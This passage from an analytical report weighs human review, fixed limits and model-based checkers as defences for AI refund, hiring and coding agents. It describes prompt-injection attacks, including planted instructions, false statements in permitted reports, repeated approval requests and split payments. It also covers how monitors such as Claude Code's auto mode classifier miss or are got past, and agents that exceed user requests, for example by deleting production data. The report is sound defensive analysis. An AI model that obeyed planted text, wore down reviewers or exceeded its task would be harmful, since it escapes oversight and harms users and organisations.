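| $2,000 | 63% | Impossible |

"Impossible" means that even reviewing every claim would leave fraud profitable. At the lower catch rate this happens above about $525.

Random review can be worth its cost as a deterrent even when the fraud it catches doesn't justify it. Reviewing a $200 claim costs $4 and saves an expected 36 cents, so under the basic rule the retailer shouldn't review it. But randomly reviewing 9% of such claims costs only about 38 cents per claim submitted, while undeterred manipulation costs 60 cents per claim, so the retailer saves money if the reviews stop the fraud altogether. If clerks catch 13.6% of manipulated claims, the same deterrence costs $1.66 per claim, and the retailer would do better to accept the losses.

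The penalty matters as much as the share of claims reviewed. Even a retailer that reviews everything deters nobody unless

*F* > *sL* × (1 − *h*) / *h*

For the $200 claim, the penalty needed to deter cheating is $40 at the better catch rate and about $380 at the worse one. Closing a customer's account might cost him $40 in future refunds, but perhaps not $380. Job applicants who hide text often risk almost nothing, because an employer who finds it usually just rejects them, and they probably would not have got the job anyway. The lawyers in Parauapebas, by contrast, paid a fine of about US$16,000. Employers who can't impose a penalty will have to rely on detecting hidden text, since random checks alone won't deter applicants.

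The calculation assumes that fraudsters know the odds and respond to them, which many won't. If the policy succeeds and manipulation stops, clerks will find nothing, and a manager who counts only the frauds they catch will be tempted to cancel the reviews as a waste of money. Clerks who never see a bad claim also miss more when one arrives, so the catch rate that deterrence depends on would fall.

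### Why the catch rate falls as reviews increase

All these figures are based on a fixed *h* for the clerk, but *h* depends partly on how much the retailer sends her. If it fell from 17% to 5% over a session, as it did among Anthropic's testers, the amount above which an unflagged claim in the refund example is worth reviewing would rise from about $7,800 to about $26,700, because the retailer would pay the same for the clerk's time and get less from it.

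Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable as the workload grows. The reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 10, 25 or 50 actions, depending on the version, and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further action until reliability reaches 20%. Software scored 125 actions by a coding agent for risk, and Turan compared policies that sent the reviewer different shares of them. The policy that let through the fewest dangerous actions sent 64% to 72% of all actions for review. When the reviewer could check 50 actions without mistakes, that policy let through 22% of dangerous actions, compared with 39% when the reviewer checked everything.

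Turan assumed reviewer fatigue instead of measuring it, so the simulation shows what follows from fatigue but cannot give a retailer its best review rate. Reviewing more claims can catch less fraud because the extra claims arrive mixed in with the risky ones and take attention away from them. If the extra claims all came at the end of the day, reviewing them should only add to the total caught, since even a tired clerk has some chance of noticing a fraud.

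Suppose a retailer receives 500 claims a day, five of them manipulated, and its software flags 50 claims that include four of the five. A clerk catches 60% of manipulated claims among her first 50 reviews and 10% after that. If she reviews only the flagged claims, she catches 2.4 a day on average. If she reviews all 500 in the order they arrive, she catches 15% of the manipulated claims on average, or 0.75 a day. The 450 additional reviews cost $1,800 a day, yet she catches less fraud. If she reviewed the flagged claims first and then the rest, she would catch 2.5 a day, 0.1 more than if she reviewed only the flagged claims, for the same extra $1,800.

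The retailer should therefore rank claims by expected saving and stop when the next review would save less than it costs. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* proves that, in this order, each additional review saves no more than the one before, even if the reviewer never tires. Fatigue makes the savings per review fall faster. The ranking has to use facts that the outsider can't write, for the same reasons that the model's confidence was a poor guide.

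Reviewers may check less carefully even when they aren't tired. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer with a growing backlog, where each minute spent on one draft delays all the others. Her best response is to examine only the riskiest drafts and approve those of middling risk without review. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly argues that skimming is rational for a well-meaning reviewer when the harm from a missed defect seems remote. It cites research in which people checked more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious to them.

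An AI reviewer behaved similarly in *Counting the Bandages* (2026). Its instructions said that fully checking a document took 27 minutes and that a missed error wasted 10 hours, so checking saved time on average when more than 4.5% of documents contained an error. The reviewer almost always checked everything or nothing, and it switched near that rate. The experiment involved no people, but a clerk who knows that 1% of claims are bad faces a similar choice many times a day. Managers who want her to keep checking have to make each check quicker or show her what a missed fraud costs.

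Outsiders also add to the reviewer's workload whenever they submit claims, so the retailer doesn't fully control the length of the queue.

### What organisations rarely measure

A retailer usually knows what its clerks cost per hour and how many claims they handle, but seldom knows the other quantities in the rule. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* makes this complaint about companies that report how much AI-written code goes through human review, because the volume doesn't show how closely reviewers looked, how many defects they missed, or whether they ever changed a decision. *The Checking Problem* finds that trials of AI tools report accuracy but almost never report whether a person could tell when the tool was wrong, although that largely determines the cost of review.

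The numbers that organisations do have matter least, because they are the least uncertain. A clerk's time per claim might be uncertain by a factor of two, but the catch rates in the table differ by a factor of more than four, and the success rates in Baxi and colleagues' experiments by a factor of about thirteen. An error in any of these numbers changes the break-even loss by the same factor, so a retailer that has timed its reviews precisely may still be wrong about the threshold by a factor of fifty.

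The rate of wrongful refusals is especially easy to overlook because a legitimate customer who gives up after a refusal looks the same in the records as a fraudster who does. In the worked example, raising that rate from 1% to 10% changed the threshold more than replacing the good reviewer with the poor one.

The US food assistance programme shows that routine measurement is possible. Every month, state officials draw a random sample of households receiving benefits. Auditors re-examine the files, interview the recipients again and collect new information about their circumstances. They record where in the case each error arose and why, and they count underpayments as well as overpayments. From October 2027, states whose errors reach 6% of benefits will have to pay part of the cost themselves, which gives them a strong reason to reduce errors.

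A private company could copy the method on a smaller scale, though not cheaply. If 1% of claims are manipulated and auditors recognise all of them, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten manipulated claims, and the true rate could still plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%. Depending on the true rate, the $2,200 threshold could be as low as about $1,200 or as high as about $4,400.

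## Can human review be the only safeguard?

The cost of a clerk's mistake depends on what her approval allows the software to do. If the software can refund only the price of an order to the card that paid for it, a manipulated claim she misses costs the retailer the price of that order. If it can send any amount to any account, the same mistake could cost far more. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) compares human review with and without such limits.

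The researchers built 13 tasks for an agent with 12 tools. Five tools only read from sources such as email, web pages and files, and the planted instruction reaches the agent through them. The other seven take actions such as sending email, deleting files or setting a value on industrial equipment. The researchers evaluated every defence with the same program, which compared each action the agent carried out with what the user's request authorised. They rated the harm of each kind of action, from 3 for writing a file to 10 for leaking confidential data. An episode's harm was the rating of its highest-rated unauthorised action, and they counted 8 or more as severe.

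They tested defences that rely on a model's judgement, fixed limits, human approval and taint tracking. The fixed limits came in four strengths. For the retailer, the weakest would let the model use the refund tool but not the email tool. The second would also run simple checks on the values in each refund, and the third would add checks for disguised values. The strongest, a task-bound limit, would allow only what this task needs, such as a refund of up to £900 on order 4471 to the card used to pay for it.

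How well the limits work depends heavily on their details. Of 33 attack variants that could do harm, the list of allowed tools let through 27, the simple checks 18, the hardened checks 6 and the task-bound limits 1.

### What two real models did

Aljumaily and colleagues tested the first two kinds of defence on two small models with downloadable weights, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, using 156 attacks per defence on each model. The table shows how often the attacker's action took effect.

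| Defence | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% |
| Warning in the prompt | 65% | 55% |
| Warning, with outside text marked | 42% | 40% |
| Outside text marked, plus a detector | 10% | 0% |
| List of allowed tools | 42% | 67% |
| Hardened checks on values | 9% | 22% |
| Task-bound limits | 1% | 8% |

The task-bound limits, enforced in code, blocked nearly all of the attacker's actions that the models proposed, but they did not make the models harder to fool. With the limits in place, the smaller model still proposed the attacker's action in 64% of episodes and the larger one in 84%. The 14 actions that got through all came from one task, in which the planted text made the model falsify a report it had permission to write.

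The detector, the same model used as a classifier, outperformed the task-bound limits on the larger model. But the researchers fixed their attacks in advance, and Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that defences of this type rarely hold once attackers adapt. A fixed limit permits the same actions however inventive the attacker is.

The task-bound limits did not reduce the share of honest tasks that either model completed. The larger model completed 99% with or without them. The smaller one improved from 50% to 71%, because the limits blocked unauthorised actions that it attempted without any attacker's help.

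### Human review in simulation

Aljumaily and colleagues had no human participants in their study and never ran human approval or taint tracking with a real model. All their results on review come from a simulation in which they chose the reviewer's error rate.

The table shows results for the harshest version, in which the simulated model obeys every planted instruction and tries another variant whenever something stops it. "Taint review" means that once untrusted text has entered the session, the reviewer also sees actions with a harm rating as low as 3. Otherwise she sees only severe ones.

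| Safeguards | Episodes with a severe action | Mean harm (0–10) | Referrals per honest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10.00 | 0 |
| Taint review only | 100% | 10.00 | 0.60 |
| List of allowed tools and taint review | 54% | 5.92 | 0.57 |
| Hardened checks and taint review | 2% | 1.70 | 0.56 |
| Task-bound limits only | 0% | 0.69 | 0 |
| Task-bound limits, and review of severe actions | 0% | 0.69 | 0.31 |
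| Task-bound limits and taint review | 0% | 0.26 | 0.57 |

Review alone failed completely because the model could keep asking. If a reviewer stops each bad request with probability *h*, and her decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* requests gets through is

1 − *hⁿ*

If a reviewer catches each harmful request with 90% probability, independently of the others, the chance that at least one gets through is 10% for one request and 93% for 25. Even when Aljumaily and colleagues removed reviewer fatigue, severe actions still happened in 92.6% of episodes.

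Review alone did much better against a single attempt on a model that sometimes resists, cutting the attack success rate from 63% to 18%. However, the task-bound limits cut it to 4% without a reviewer. A good clerk reviewing decisions would therefore give real protection to a retailer whose fraudsters try once and give up.

When task-bound limits were in place, asking the reviewer about severe actions added no protection, because the limits had already blocked all of them. She helped only with minor actions that the limits permitted. If an organisation has strong limits and asks its staff to review only the most dangerous actions, those reviews may be unable to catch anything.

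The zero for severe actions is partly a result of the test's design, because the task-bound limits permitted exactly what the judging program counted as authorised. Real rules have gaps. When the researchers gave each rule only an 80% chance of being present, mean harm rose to 1.62 with the limits alone and to 0.80 with taint review added. With a 60% chance, the figures were 3.21 and 2.17. With no rules, both were 10, so review can make up for some missing rules but can't replace them all.

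The safeguards also need to work independently of one another. When taint tracking failed completely, harm behind the task-bound limits returned to 0.69 but went no higher. Behind the weaker hardened checks, the researchers tried to save the reviewer's time by sending her only the most severe actions unless the session carried a taint mark. This was harmless while the marks worked, but when they failed, the share of episodes with severe actions rose from 1.7% to 7.7%.

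### A cap on approval requests

If a reviewer fails under repeated requests, software can limit how many she receives. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a cap on requests per episode, after which the software refuses any more without asking her.

With review and taint tracking but no fixed limits, a cap of one request cut severe actions from 100% of episodes to 17%, and a cap of two cut them to 37%. A cap of eight had almost no effect. The cap of one also reduced completed honest tasks from 99.5% to 95.4%, presumably because some of them need more than one approval, while a cap of two barely reduced them. When the task-bound limits were also in place, a cap of one cut the remaining harm from 0.24 in that run to 0.04 and reduced completed honest tasks by half a percentage point.

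Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver facing repeated requests. The attack always succeeded without limits on prompting and succeeded 45% to 60% of the time with them. Limits give an attacker fewer chances, but stopping each remaining attempt still depends on the reviewer.

The table applies the formula above to three catch rates. It shows the chance that at least one bad request gets through.

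| Requests allowed | 90% catch rate | 60% catch rate | 13.6% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 40% | 86% |
| 2 | 19% | 64% | 98% |
| 5 | 41% | 92% | Nearly 100% |

The retailer's clerk sees only one request per claim, so repeated requests would be new claims. With a cap, the software would limit how many times a customer, card or address can resubmit a refused claim. The cap should probably allow at least one resubmission, because an honest customer may have forgotten to attach the photograph.

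### A less vigilant reviewer

The 90% column comes from the simulation, where the reviewer's catch rate is

90% × (1 − 0.3*L*) × 0.93ᵏ

*L* is the number of referrals per honest task, which represents the reviewer's workload, and *k* is the number of earlier attempts and requests. At 0.6 referrals per honest task, she catches 74% of bad first requests and 38% of bad tenth requests. Her catch rate would fall to 13.6%, the overall rate for Anthropic's testers, after about two dozen requests. The participants in Yan's experiment caught 59.6%, well below her rate on first requests.

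Aljumaily and colleagues concluded that review alone fails, and a weaker reviewer strengthens that conclusion. Their finding that review helps behind fixed limits still holds, but the benefit shrinks. The task-bound limits alone left a mean harm of 0.69. At best, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of the remaining attacks could reduce that to about 0.60, and one who catches 60% could reduce it to about 0.28. The first would prevent less than a quarter of the harm that the simulated reviewer prevented, with the same 0.57 referrals per honest task.

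If an action needs both a reviewer's approval and permission under fixed limits, a poor reviewer does little harm, because her mistakes can't allow anything the limits forbid. That protection disappears if the limits only send actions to her for approval. In Yan's experiment, one group of participants wrote their own rules for the assistant, and each rule could allow an action, forbid it or make the assistant ask first. The assistant carried out 148 actions that went beyond the user's request, and participants had approved 133 of them when asked. Organisations should therefore forbid outright the actions that nobody should ever approve.

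*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) applies this idea to agents that manage server software. Its design lets an agent read freely, requires approval before the agent changes a live system, and bars it from deleting anything there. Each approval covers one exact action and expires, so the agent can't reuse it for something else.

### Limiting what the model can return

A decision system needs different limits from an agent that runs commands. The retailer's model already returns only a verdict, an amount and a reason. The retailer could restrict it further by having it choose one label for the complaint, such as "arrived damaged", "wrong item" or "changed mind". Ordinary code would then check the dates in the retailer's records and make the decision. The planted service log entry in the sofa claim would have no effect, because the code would never take a date from the customer's attachment.

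Several of the design patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues proposed in 2025 work this way. Their isolated CV screener uses the map-reduce pattern. In another use of that pattern, a separate copy of the model reads each file and may answer only yes or no to a question such as whether the file is an invoice, so a malicious file can at most get itself counted as an invoice. In their example of context minimisation, a car dealer's chatbot turns a customer's request into a database query, then deletes the customer's words before writing the quote, so a planted demand for a huge discount never reaches the step that produces the price.

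These restrictions lose information. The chatbot can't respond to anything the customer said that didn't fit the query. The retailer's labels work only for problems somebody anticipated, and the code would refuse an honest customer who phoned in time if nobody logged her call. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest reducing a CV to fields such as years of experience and highest degree, which would disadvantage an applicant whose strengths fit none of them. A line planted in the CV can still inflate any of these fields. The retailer can check its own records, so it gains much more from this kind of limit than the employer does.

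### Spending caps and delays

Spending caps, like thresholds for review, have to cover totals as well as single payments. Kodathala and colleagues tested an attack that split one payment into small pieces. It always succeeded when the system had no limit on the total and never did when there was one. When their simulated system required approval only for large amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions, mostly through actions that needed no approval.

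The retailer could therefore cap the total that its software refunds automatically in a day, at £5,000 for example, so that nobody could take more than that through automatic refunds, however many names they used. Honest customers would have to wait for a clerk if a faulty batch of lamps brought in enough genuine claims to reach the cap, or if a fraudster used up the day's allowance. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* describes similar caps on spending and on changes per period, and a rule that passes the matter to a person after repeated refusals.

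Delay gives the organisation time to reverse a decision before it does damage. In joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners tell organisations to prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains," Cybersecurity Dive reports.

Holding a refund for two days helps only if the claim is checked during that time. Otherwise the fraudster just gets his money later. Software could use the two days to compare the claim with others and find that twenty repairers' reports share the same wording, which it could not have detected when the first one arrived. The drawback is that the woman with the broken lamp waits two days for money she could have had in minutes. The retailer can delay fewer refunds by holding only claims in which a deciding fact depends on the customer's word.

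### Separating the document from the instructions

Barach's *ResumeShield* cleans a CV in stages before the model reads it. The software first deletes everything a browser would not display, then removes invisible characters and replaces lookalike letters from other alphabets. Next it blanks out phrases that match known commands. Finally it places the remaining text between markers that label it as data, after deleting any copies of those markers from the CV so that an applicant can't end the data section early.

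Barach switched three cleaning stages on and off to see what each contributed. Blanking out commands alone left 61% of attacks successful, and deleting undisplayed text alone left 33%. All three stages together left 17%.

The fence alone left none, but it could not fail in this simulation. The results for the cleaning stages are more believable because those stages faced a harsh test, in which the simulated model obeyed every command it recognised outside the fence.

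Real models respect markers only partly. In *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), marking outside text cut the attack success rate from 38% to 28% on GPT-4o and from 12% to 4% on Claude Sonnet 3.5, but raised it from 12% to 15% on Llama 3.3. The protection from marking therefore depends on whether the model respects it. Deleting undisplayed text sets a fixed limit, because the model can't follow an order, or believe a planted skill, that it never receives.

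Cleaning takes less than half a millisecond per document, so an employer has no reason to skip it to save time. Its main drawback is that it may delete legitimate text from an untidy template. Barach's first version also doesn't cover PDF or word processor files, the formats most people use to send CVs. The software should keep a copy of whatever it deletes, because a clerk needs that evidence if the claim reaches her.

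### Planning before reading

Software can also restrict an agent to the plan it wrote before reading any untrusted text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this pattern plan-then-execute. If the user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss, the plan is to read the calendar and email the boss. An instruction planted in a calendar entry can't add a third step or change the recipient, but it can change what the email says.

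CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, uses two language models. One sees only the user's request and writes a short program. The other, which has no tools, extracts values from the untrusted text. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where every value came from, so it can refuse, for example, to send a confidential file to an address that appeared in a stranger's email.

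*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) proposes a stricter design for small models. The model commits to its actions before reading anything, and code then rejects any action whose recipient, amount or destination does not appear in the user's request.

Aljumaily and colleagues quote CaMeL's completion rate on AgentDojo, a standard set of 97 agent tasks. Xu and colleagues ran both systems on the same tasks with 15 downloadable models, most of them small. Li and colleagues wrote 60 harder tasks. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) measured a different system, which checks every tool call against the owner's rules. The table shows how many tasks agents completed in each test when nobody attacked them. The last row instead gives the share of requested jobs completed.

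| Test | No limits | With limits |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, CaMeL's published result | 84% | 77% |
| AgentDojo, 15 downloadable models | 59% | 25% (CaMeL), 28% (CapLite) |
| Li and colleagues' tasks, GPT-4o | 53% | 0% (CaMeL) |
| *If Agents Were Angels*, four models | 79% | 61% |

The security gains were large. In Xu and colleagues' tests, attackers succeeded about 17% of the time against undefended agents, 20 times in 13,935 attempts against CaMeL, and never against CapLite. CaMeL's losses on the downloadable models came largely from programs that would not run.

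CaMeL completed none of the tasks in Li and colleagues' tests because each one required the agent to change its plan after reading something, such as a checkout page asking it to log in first. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require this. The researchers also told the agents never to ask the user for confirmation, so nobody could approve the extra step. With DRIFT, a system that can revise its plan under supervision, GPT-4o completed 30% of the tasks, and attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time. Wang and colleagues found in their survey that most defences can't handle tasks in which the next step depends on what the agent reads.

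The last row of the table makes the limits look worse than they were, because many of the jobs that agents completed without them were unsafe. With the limits, the share of jobs completed both usefully and safely rose by about 22 percentage points.

Refund claims need little replanning. Software can read each claim, check it against the records, and pay or refuse it in the same order every time, so the retailer loses almost nothing by fixing the plan in advance. But a fixed plan doesn't stop a false claim, and neither does a plan that a clerk approves. *PlanGuard* (2026) describes the same gap for a request such as "Pay the bill in the email". The software can confirm that the user asked for a payment, but not that the amount is right. CapLite would ask the user to confirm the amount, which requires human review again. A purchase order in the company's own records would settle the amount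 without that review.

In any design, a model should not write the rules that limit it. Xu and colleagues tested a system called Progent in which the agent's own model wrote the rules and code enforced them. Attackers got through on 14 of the 15 models.

### The false statement in a permitted field

In the simulation, three of the 13 tasks remained open to attack even with the task-bound limits in place. Aljumaily and colleagues describe attacks that put false statements in reports the agent was allowed to write and fraudulent links in emails it was allowed to send. Code can check that a report goes to the right file, but not whether the report is correct when it says the pressure in a pipe is normal.

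The researchers' harm score probably understates this problem because it depends on the kind of action, not its content. A false safety report scored 3, the same as any other unauthorised file. If such reports had scored 9, the same as changing the equipment's settings, the mean harm with the task-bound limits in place would have been about 2.1 instead of 0.69.

Fixed limits protect decision systems less well than they protect agents that manage equipment. An equipment agent can do many dangerous things that its task never requires, and limits can forbid all of them. In a refund system, the harmful action is usually issuing a refund, which is the system's purpose. Fixed limits keep a dishonest customer's gain small and stop him from reaching other customers' money, but they can't block his false claim that a lamp arrived broken without also blocking the same claim from an honest customer.

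A human reviewer may be able to catch false or inconsistent claims in the input. A clerk reading a repairer's report on a sofa may notice that a loose leg after seven months sounds like wear, not damage in transit, even if no rule mentions loose legs. A recruiter can ask an applicant to describe a project that used the software listed on her CV. An engineer who receives a report of normal pressure can look at the gauge. Another model might notice some of the same inconsistencies, but it can't go and look at the gauge.

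Aljumaily and colleagues say that their defences do not help when nobody can judge a statement. The retailer can still ask the customer to return the lamp before it pays. If collecting an £80 lamp costs more than the fraud it would prevent, the retailer can pay without collecting it and use its running total for each customer to limit its losses.

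## Can a second model do the reviewing?

A second model could check every repairer's report for the inconsistencies a clerk might notice, without getting tired or keeping the lamp's owner waiting. Many programmers already leave approvals to a second model. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check in Claude Code's auto mode stopped 89% of the dangerous commands, while human testers stopped 13.6%. By late November 2026, according to *Permission modes* in Anthropic's product documentation, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor started in auto mode on every plan. Scripted runs, which nobody watches, still start in manual mode, as do sessions in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health privacy law.

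### How auto mode checks an action

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to tidy up a project, and the agent proposes deleting hundreds of files from cloud storage. Claude Code handles the proposal in a fixed sequence of steps.

1. Ordinary code compares the action with rules set by the user or her organisation. A "deny" rule blocks it, an "ask" rule sends it to her, and an "allow" rule usually lets it run. Auto mode ignores allow rules so broad that they would permit almost any command.
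2. Code lets through most actions that only read, and most edits to files in the project folder.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, a separate model, which is Claude Sonnet 5 by default.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives a reason and can look for a safer way.

By default, the classifier blocks mass deletion in cloud storage, production deployments, running code straight from the internet, granting access permissions and merging code that no person has approved. The user can lift many of these blocks, but she has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous. Her approval then covers one action unless she says otherwise. Under Anthropic's rules, the classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to outside destinations. To send them, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

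After auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, it pauses and Claude Code asks the user to approve actions again. In a scripted run there is usually nobody to ask, so the blocked action doesn't run and the agent continues without it.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage classifier. A fast filter answers only "block" or "allow", with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it answers "block", the model considers the same material again and reasons before deciding. In tests of an early version, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions from Anthropic's own staff, and the second stage cut this to 0.4%. But the second stage also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The tests included only 52 dangerous actions, all real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, so the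 true miss rate with both stages could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

### What Anthropic's other tests found

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode.

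The comparison is weaker than it looks because users chose their own mode. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves, so manual sessions may have included more risky work. The percentages also don't account for how often the safety systems flagged sessions in each mode, and Anthropic's article doesn't give those rates. If the systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto sessions, there would be 63 serious harms per 100,000 manual sessions and 72 per 100,000 auto sessions.

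Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the attacks that Apollo shared, and Apollo then tested it on others that Anthropic had not seen. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. This is good evidence that the improvement applied to new attacks. The results do not give a miss rate for ordinary use, because the attacks were deliberately malicious.

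Anthropic also commissioned a prompt-injection test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each against every model. That made 720 attempts per model to make it do things such as leak data or commit fraud. No attempt succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, 5.83% of attempts succeeded with an automatic reviewer on, and 19.03% succeeded when the agent had full access and no reviewer.

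The zeros reflect the Claude models' own resistance to the attacks more than the classifier's effect. With the permission checks switched off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, or about twice in 2,160 attempts if the figure covers the same three models. Auto mode therefore had almost no successful attacks to prevent. The OpenAI results show a larger drop, from about 137 successes to 42, though Codex's sandbox (a sealed-off environment that limits what commands can reach) may explain part of it.

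Repeating a scenario ten times also provides less information than testing ten different scenarios. Zero successes in 720 independent attempts would make a true success rate above about 0.4% unlikely, but if each scenario always gave the same result, that limit would be about 4%. The testers had optimised the attacks in advance against an older Claude model, and OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer after the test. Weeks later, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger said he had got past auto mode in most of his trials.

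### Tests by university researchers

Anthropic has not released the classifier's source code or offered the classifier as a separate product, so *Ajar* (2026), a comparison of agent defences, had to measure it inside Claude Code.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested an early version of auto mode on requests with unclear limits. They wrote 128 requests, such as asking an agent to cancel "my stale job" on a computer cluster where other people had jobs with similar names. A fixed rule settled which jobs the agent could touch. Auto mode let through 81% of the unsafe actions. Many of these were edits to files in the project folder, and the classifier never receives such edits. It let through 70.3% of the unsafe actions it did receive.

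The classifier also blocked 31.9% of the safe actions it received and only 29.7% of the unsafe ones, so it did no better on these requests than blocking at random. Ji and colleagues designed the requests so that permitted and forbidden targets lay close together, so this was a test of hard cases, not normal use. The version they tested ran on Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more information. The result still shows how a checker can do well on obvious dangers and badly where the limits of a request are unclear.

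A newer paper, *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tested auto mode on dangers placed where its classifier would not find them. In its 102 tasks, a user asks an agent to run an ordinary project tool that also deletes or overwrites a file. Harm occurred in 62.7% of these tasks with auto mode, compared with 71.6% when nothing checked the commands. On 682 tasks from another benchmark, with more varied dangers, the figures were 14.8% and 19.7%. The researchers ran each task once and used an OpenAI model as auto mode's classifier, so a standard installation might do better or worse. They sell no competing product, but they designed a competing method, which performed best in their tests.

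### What the checker should read

If the checker reads the same planted text as the first model, that text may sway both. Anthropic therefore withholds most of it from its classifier, which receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's proposed actions. Software removes the contents of files and web pages, where an outsider's text would arrive. A separate scanner checks that material and adds a warning to the agent's prompt if it finds a likely attack.

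Software also removes the agent's own explanations, because a misled agent could write a persuasive justification for a bad action. Anthropic found that including the explanations and file contents made the classifier worse at spotting actions that went beyond the request.

Withholding text from the classifier can leave it without information it needs. If the agent asks to delete job "abc123" and the user never named it, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that name in a list or invented it. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes a trade-off in which a checker with too little context misses important details, while one with too much is exposed to prompt injection and costs more to run.

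A partial solution is to give the second model facts that an outsider can't write. After Apollo's test, Anthropic improved the classifier mainly by telling it more about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a project contains unsaved work. Ordinary software looks up the state of the project. A retailer could do the same by giving a checker the delivery date and the telephone log, but not the repairer's report.

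Another reply is that a model can detect an attack that would have fooled it in a different role. In *PromptArmor*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 both as an agent and as a filter that removed planted instructions before the agent read the text. The filter reduced the share of goals that attackers achieved from 54.5% to zero. When the researchers used software to search for attacks that would get past the filter, the success rate was only 0.34%. The model may have done better as a filter because that job is narrower than the agent's.

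That success doesn't extend to planted facts, which is why PromptArmor missed nearly all the manipulated CVs in Zhang and colleagues' test. Attackers who spend longer adapting might also do better, as they did against most of the defences Nasr and colleagues tested.

### Shared blind spots

Two checkers protect much better than one only if they make different mistakes. If each misses a share *m* of the bad cases, the share that both miss is

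*m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*)

where *r* is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always miss the same cases. Two checkers that each miss 11% would together miss 1.2% if they were independent, about 6% at a correlation of one half, and 11% if their mistakes were identical.

Using a second model from another company may not make the two models' errors much less correlated. Wu and colleagues tested five checkers that work from text, including auto mode and models from OpenAI and Alibaba. On tasks with a hidden danger, harm still occurred in 63% to 94% of cases, depending on the checker. None of the checkers received the information that would have revealed the danger.

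The researchers' system, Caper, first runs the command in a sealed copy of the project, then gives the checker a short report of which files changed and what the command tried to contact. If the checker blocks the command, software restores the earlier copy. To test whether the checker could tell dangerous tasks from safe ones, the researchers paired each dangerous task with a "safe twin" that had the same request and command but a harmless tool. With the report, the checker blocked the harmful command in 84% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 1% of the twins. Without the report, the same model blocked 62% of the twins.

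When the researchers asked the model to predict the effects from the command and the files it used, it prevented slightly more harm but still blocked 62% of the twins. The model needed evidence of what had happened. The clerk who sees only a summary of the sofa claim has the same problem. A retailer can't test a refund in a sealed copy, but it can give the checker records that differ between an honest claim and a false one. If no such records exist, adding more models won't help.

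### No guarantee, and nobody to hold responsible

Willison wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results, but his larger objection is that a check which usually works gives no guarantee. In March 2026, he wrote that he trusted limits on file and network access far more than protections based on prompts (Willison, 2026). He now favours running agents without any data or tools that could cause harm.

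A model checker, like a human approver, gives less protection against repeated attempts. If it misses 11% of bad actions at random, there is about a 90% chance that at least one of 20 gets through. Real misses are less random, since the classifier will often block the same action every time. Auto mode's limit of three blocks in a row also restricts how long an agent can keep trying. Still, the calculation shows why a checker shouldn't be a payment system's only protection against outsiders.

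Defenders of model review can reply that human reviewers offer no guarantee either, and usually have a lower catch rate. That is a good argument for replacing a person who clicks through prompts, but not for removing fixed limits or replacing a careful reviewer who has time and good evidence. Anthropic likewise says auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

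A model can't be held responsible for its decision. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at the software company Gusto says he still checks each action by hand when he works on live systems, because "you're still responsible for what happens". A company that lets a model approve refunds also remains responsible for them. A company can keep a record of every verdict, but that doesn't give a rejected job applicant a person to appeal to. A second model's review also doesn't count as "meaningful human involvement" under UK law, so a rejection that two models agree on is still a solely automated decision.

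### From commands to claims

Most of this evidence comes from programming, which suits a model-based checker unusually well. The programmer's request is trusted, so the classifier can check whether an action fits it. Many dangerous actions, such as publishing a company's passwords, are almost never part of a programming task.

Neither advantage applies to a refund claim, because the harmful action is the system's normal output and the reason for it comes from the person who wants the money. If the retailer copies Anthropic and hides the customer's text from the checker, the checker has only the order record and the amount, which ordinary code can check more reliably. If the checker reads the customer's text, it gets the same false statement as the first model.

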